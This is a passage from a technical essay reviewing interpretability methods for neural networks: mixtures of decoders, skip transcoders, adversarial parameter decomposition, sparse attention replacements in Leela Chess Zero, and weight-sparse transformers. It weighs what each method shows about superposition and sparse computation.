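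However, counting active units favors the mixtures, because their units are larger. In a stream with d dimensions, an active transcoder feature uses 2d weights, while an active map uses 65d at rank 32 and 1,025d at rank 512. Ten active maps of rank 32 therefore use as many weights as 325 active transcoder features. So the mixture's lower error at equal L0 doesn't mean that it gives a shorter description of what the layer does on a token.

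The mixture's better Jacobian match is also ambiguous. A transcoder with five active features can respond to small input changes along at most five directions, while ten maps of rank 32 can respond along up to 320. These extra directions could improve the match partly by letting the mixture copy interference, which a faithful sparse network would leave out.

The switches are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. For example, one is active on periods and another on Spanish text. The maps are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and listed the pairs of features that each map connects most strongly, but the lists made little sense, presumably because of interference weights. The maps were easier to interpret in attribution graphs. In one graph, a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a "France" map. Some maps in the graphs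 seem redundant, though. Lindsey and colleagues describe all of these results as preliminary.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, use maps of full rank and save weights by letting the maps share most of them. Their Mixture of Decoders computes

y = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ∗ Dᵀz

Here z contains the activations of a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP, and Dᵀz is that layer's output. Each unit n has a vector cₙ and an activation aₙ, and only a few units are active at a time. The asterisk means multiplying corresponding numbers. If the dense layer's output is (2, 4) and two units with vectors (1, 1) and (0.5, −1) are active at strength 1, the vectors add up to (1.5, 0) and the result is (3, 0).

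Oldfield and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. For Llama, they compared a mixture of 86,015 units with a transcoder of 98,304 features, and both had about 604 million weights per layer. In all four models, the mixtures preserved the original model's next-token loss better than transcoders at every level of sparsity, and their reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. Their units did about as well as transcoder features at detecting known concepts and steering the model's text.

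The mixtures may fit well simply because the formula lets them copy the original MLP. If the dense layer has the original MLP's weights, and one unit is always active at strength 1 with a vector of ones, the mixture equals the original MLP exactly with only that unit active. Training seems to find something similar, since Oldfield and colleagues report that the mixtures learn a shared unit that performs a common base transformation. The mixtures are also much more accurate when the dense layer uses a nonlinearity like the original's instead of a ReLU. The replacement therefore still contains the dense neurons, and a low number of active units is weak evidence that the layer's computation is sparse.

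Skip transcoders, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose proposed in 2025, have a milder version of this problem. A skip transcoder adds a dense linear path to an ordinary transcoder:

y ≈ Dᵀz + Sᵀx

The matrix S acts on every token and can mix all dimensions of the input. It can absorb any nearly linear part of the MLP's behavior without adding to L0. Oldfield and colleagues found that their mixtures fit better than skip transcoders at every level of sparsity, although the extra path adds 10 million weights to the skip transcoder for Llama.

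The mixtures fit a modified form of the hypothesis, in which the model simulates small dense circuits, as in the construction of *Circuits in Superposition*. A linear map would describe each of these circuits better than a list of single directions. But a more flexible unit tends to fit better regardless of what the layer computes. A useful control would be to build an MLP out of known single-direction features in superposition and train both kinds of replacement on it. If the mixtures fit better there too, their advantage on language models would not be evidence about the model's natural units.

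### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, who object to fitting new functions to a model's activations, split up the original weights instead. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the activations point along v and writes that amount along u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder is the difference between the matrix and the sum of the parts, and training keeps it small.

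A second network takes the original model's activations as input and gives every part, at every token, a causal importance between 0 and 1. Removing a part with importance 0, fully or partly, should not change the model's output, while a part with importance 1 has to stay. Training pushes the importances down, so that the network assigns high importance to as few parts as possible.

To check these claims, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model with altered weights. They multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. The loss is the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. In some runs the numbers are random. In others, a gradient search looks for the numbers that increase the loss most, which is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

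Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a much weaker check. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, so W is the identity matrix. Its natural parts are P₁, which copies the first number, and P₂, which copies the second. If the input (1, 1) is very common, the decomposition could add a part M with ½ in all four entries, and another part −M to keep the sum equal to W. On (1, 1), M alone gives the correct output, so the decomposition needs one part where the layer uses two. This is the same saving that led to the datapoint feature in Olah's transcoder. But P₁ now counts as unimportant on (1, 1), so it may be half present in one of the random runs. The output is then (1.5, 1), which raises the loss.

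The method also penalizes parts that matter on many tokens, because a single part can serve several unrelated circuits. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons, and groups of eight circuits share the same neurons at one end. The eight corresponding parts add up to one matrix of the same simple form, so without the extra penalty nothing would favor separating them.

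### What the decomposition reproduces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to their four-layer language model, which has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the vocabulary matrices. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 parts, or 2.1 percent of the live ones, mattered at each token position.

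| Parts in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 comes from using all the parts, so it shows only that they nearly add up to the original weights. The runs that use only the important parts test sparsity, and their loss is 0.23 to 0.31 higher than the original's. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant parts lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so together those parts must hold something useful.

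The decomposition breaks down when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. The altered model's KL divergence from the original is 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps the altered model is worse than that, even though the search has changed only parts that the method classifies as largely unimportant.

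This breakdown could mean that the method mislabels parts that matter, or it could be what the 2022 hypothesis predicts. If unused circuits leak interference into the active ones, a thorough search can find a combination of thousands of small leaks that together swamp the signal. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point, and say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand. Until someone works out how much damage interference alone could cause, the breakdown isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

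Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. The decomposition raised the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or active weights. But it had been trained to match the final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to match each MLP's output. When they gave the methods the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a consistent lead, though its results still depended less on how they tested it. Its parts were also about as coherent as the features of transcoders trained layer by layer, as measured by whether a language model could pick out the one text in a set on which a part was not active.

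### Fewer parts than neurons

The original model has 3,072 neurons in each of four layers, or 12,288 in all. The decomposition has 9,972 live parts, including those in the attention matrices. In one layer that Bushnaq and colleagues break down, 386 of the 848 live parts belong to attention and 462 to the MLP's two matrices, compared with 3,072 neurons in the original MLP.

The number of live parts is also low compared with the number that singular value decomposition, a standard technique, could produce. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so the technique would split them into at most 18,432 parts of the same form. If the model's computation relied heavily on superposition, one would expect more live parts than this, but there are only about half as many. Even the layer with the most live parts has 3,709, fewer than the 4,608 that the technique could produce from its six matrices.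 Single matrices could still have more live parts than their rank.

So the method has not found a network wider than the original. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the model has more features than neurons, because counting parts is not the same as counting features.

A feature that comes up less than once in a million tokens wouldn't normally have a live part, and the 2022 argument for superposition relied on such rare features. Some parts also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along v and another when they pointed the opposite way. The runs with only the important parts recover just 8 to 12 percent of the pretraining compute, so the missing computation could be spread over many rare features. A four-layer model with 67 million parameters may also have learned too little to require many more features than neurons.

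The parts aren't units of a network either, since they describe weights and the original neurons still do the nonlinear work. If three parts feed the same neuron, its activation depends on their sum, so one part's contribution depends on the others. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs between parts, but note that computing the model's output from such a graph still requires the model itself. In a first look at how parts interact at neurons, they found signs that the interactions are simpler than the worst case. For now, the method shows which weights matter on a given token, but it doesn't provide the sparse network's own rule for computing one layer from the previous one.

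Even so, the parts have predictable effects. Bushnaq and colleagues took a part involved in completing emoticons and changed its write vector by hand so that it would promote the letter "o" after a colon. The model became more likely to write "o" there. They chose this example because few parts seemed to be involved. An ordinary fine-tuning method with 947 training examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. The success is small, but editing the original weights is a more direct test than adding a transcoder's vector to the activations.

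### Replacing attention

The decomposition also covers attention matrices, so it can show whether attention has natural units. Attention heads often attend to the previous token. In the second layer of the four-layer model, one head does this most clearly, but others do it to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behavior to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, the two matrices that determine where a head attends. Both parts span several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. So a single head, like a single neuron, is not a natural unit.

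These two parts matter on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. They may well be real mechanisms, since a model can always use information about the previous token, but they don't fit a network in which every unit is rarely active.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced attention with sparse features in a version of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that chooses strong moves without searching ahead. The network has 15 layers and treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP and a low-rank sparse attention module for each attention layer.

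A feature in such an attention module has its own attention pattern and moves a single number between squares. Its activation at square i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Here w · xⱼ is what the feature reads at square j, and Aᵢⱼ is how much square i attends to square j. If the feature reads 2 on one square and 0 on all others, and i attends to that square with weight 0.8, its activation at i is 1.6. The feature then writes a fixed vector at i, scaled by this activation. Each of the 30 modules has 16,384 features, so there are about 490,000 in total, and 30 features per module are active on each square.

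The average length of a module's error is less than 0.3 times the average length of the original output, and each module explains more than 60 percent of the variance. The first figure sounds much better, but the two are compatible. Suppose the squared length of an output averages 1, of which 0.775 comes from a vector that is the same on every input. The variance is then 0.225. An error of length 0.3 has a squared length of 0.09, which leaves 40 percent of the variance unexplained. A replacement can get the constant vector right without learning anything about the position on the board. The attention modules in the middle layers explain less of the variance than the others.

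These figures describe each module separately, so they don't show how well a chess model made entirely of the replacements would play. With 30 modules in a row, the errors could add up as they do in a CLT.

Chess makes it easier to check what a feature means, because the meaning can be written as a rule. A feature for the player's own pawns was active on all of those pawns and nowhere else. Rules for tactical features matched less well. For example, a rule for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen was right on 67 percent of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10 percent of the squares that fit the rule. Three chess players rated the consistency of features and neurons from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the original neurons 2.05.

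Lin and colleagues also intervened on the original model. In one position, the queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7, because a bishop on d3 also controls that square. Three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry this information from d3 to h7. When they removed that connection from all three, the probability of the winning move fell from 28.75 to 23.35 percent. It fell to 0.7 percent when they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, but this pushes the model into a state that no position would produce. In another test, they copied a feature for squares defended by the opponent's rook onto h7, and the probability fell to 9.3 percent. This makes sense, because a rook defending h7 could recapture the queen.

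The replacement still leaves part of attention unexplained. Each feature computes its attention pattern from the whole stream, with query and key matrices that start out as copies of the original's. Lin and colleagues can therefore say what a feature moves and between which squares, but their construction doesn't break down the choice of squares into contributions from other features. The "Aunt Sally" example showed the same gap in attribution graphs.

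They believe they are the first to decompose both the MLPs and the attention of a transformer with sparse dictionaries. Drori's earlier attempt to replace both in Pythia-70M had high errors. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a whole language model, except for its vocabulary matrices, on its important parts alone, and the table above gives the losses. Neither resulting model predicted text nearly as well as the original.

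### Networks that are sparse from the start

One can also train a sparse network directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes superposition as the idea that dense models approximate "the computations of a much larger untangled sparse network". The researchers trained transformers of roughly this kind on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

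To see how a model performs a simple task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that can do it. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or the place where a layer reads or writes one number of the stream. They replaced the activations of all other nodes with their averages over the training text. Across 20 tasks, the sparse models needed circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with a similar loss.

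One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head locates the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

These four components (two neurons and two attention channels) have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The hypothesis requires this kind of sparsity, which holds for all inputs. In a CLT, by contrast, nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight.

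The size of such a network is also plausible. If 10 million of its 10 billion weights are nonzero, listing which ones takes about 11 bits each, and 4 more bits each could store their strengths. The total is about 150 million bits, which would fit into 10 million ordinary 16-bit weights. A dense model of modest size would have room for this, but not for the weights of a CLT.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M as a dense control. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an explanation that held up, a far larger share than in the dense models.

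The sparse networks are less capable, because at a fixed size, fewer nonzero weights mean a higher loss. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both loss and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

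### Readable circuits that mislead

A small, readable circuit may still not be what the network uses. Gao and colleagues found that removing just the few nodes in their circuits severely harms performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But a later replication, with models trained on simple stories, suggests that searching for small circuits can produce misleading ones.

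The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then applied the search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would learn this from ordinary text, yet the search found circuits of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a circuit for a behavior that the full model doesn't have.

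Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by choosing the opposite gender from the second name, which works only if the two people differ in gender. The search used only sentences in which they did, and many of its 100 runs found circuits that followed the second, faulty rule. When both names had the same gender, those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 81 percent on average.

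Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active on male names in the full model and, with the opposite sign, on female names in the circuit. The replication replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with zeros. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. These results are a problem for the search method, but they don't show that the weight-sparse networks are less sparse or that their connections are harder to follow.

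### Sparse neurons without sparse weights

Sparse activity seems to impose a much smaller penalty than sparse weights. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaces each MLP in a transformer with a large pool of linear neurons. A small gating network picks eight neurons in each of several parallel channels, and the layer adds up their outputs. In the largest models, less than 0.1 percent of the MLP weights are active on a token.

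Schug trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters and compared the designs at equal compute budgets. At every budget, the sparse layers were competitive with standard MLPs and other sparse designs, and often better. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the predictions worse, raising the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, an increase in loss of about 0.13 to 0.15. The layer seems to need no nonlinearity beyond choosing the neurons.

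This network has a great many units with few of them active, and nobody had to extract it from a dense network, though its attention remains dense. Its units may not each stand for one thing. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug looked at which neurons were active together. The sets for character names were similar to one another and close to those for pronouns. When Schug gave one noun the set of neurons that belonged to another, the model's choice of adjective shifted moderately toward its choice for the other noun. These results concern groups of neurons and don't show what a single neuron does. The gating network also compresses its input into 128 numbers before it scores all the neurons, so the choice of neurons could itself depend on overlapping features.

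### Does a dense model contain such a network?

Sparse networks that predict text reasonably well show that the task has sparse solutions, but not that a dense model has found one. Training or design made these networks sparse, while an ordinary model had no such pressure and could reach the same loss in another way. Similarly, a lookup table could match both layers of the earlier XOR network without following the same steps.

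One result suggests that sparse and dense models may share an algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model tracks nested lists by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail to detect nesting in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use an average too, though many other mechanisms would also get worse with length.

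Gao and colleagues connect the two kinds of network directly by training a weight-sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. There is one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest resulting values. Its decoder translates them back with another linear map.

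Training has two aims besides good predictions. The translated activations should match the real ones at each point, and predictions should stay close to the dense model's when a run starts in one model, has its activations translated at a single point, and finishes in the other.

This is nearly the condition from the literal reading of the hypothesis, R(f(h)) ≈ F(R(h)). The encoder plays the role of R, and the sparse model supplies F, including attention and sparse connections, both of which a CLT lacks. The encoder is also too simple to do much of the computing itself.

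Gao and colleagues call their results with bridges preliminary, and the approach shares some weaknesses with transcoders. The sparse model could match the dense one on ordinary text and still compute differently on unusual inputs. One step could also make up for errors in another, though the activation-matching term should limit this. A better test would be to intervene on a single node of the sparse model, translate the change through a bridge, and check whether the dense model's later layers and output respond as the sparse connections predict.
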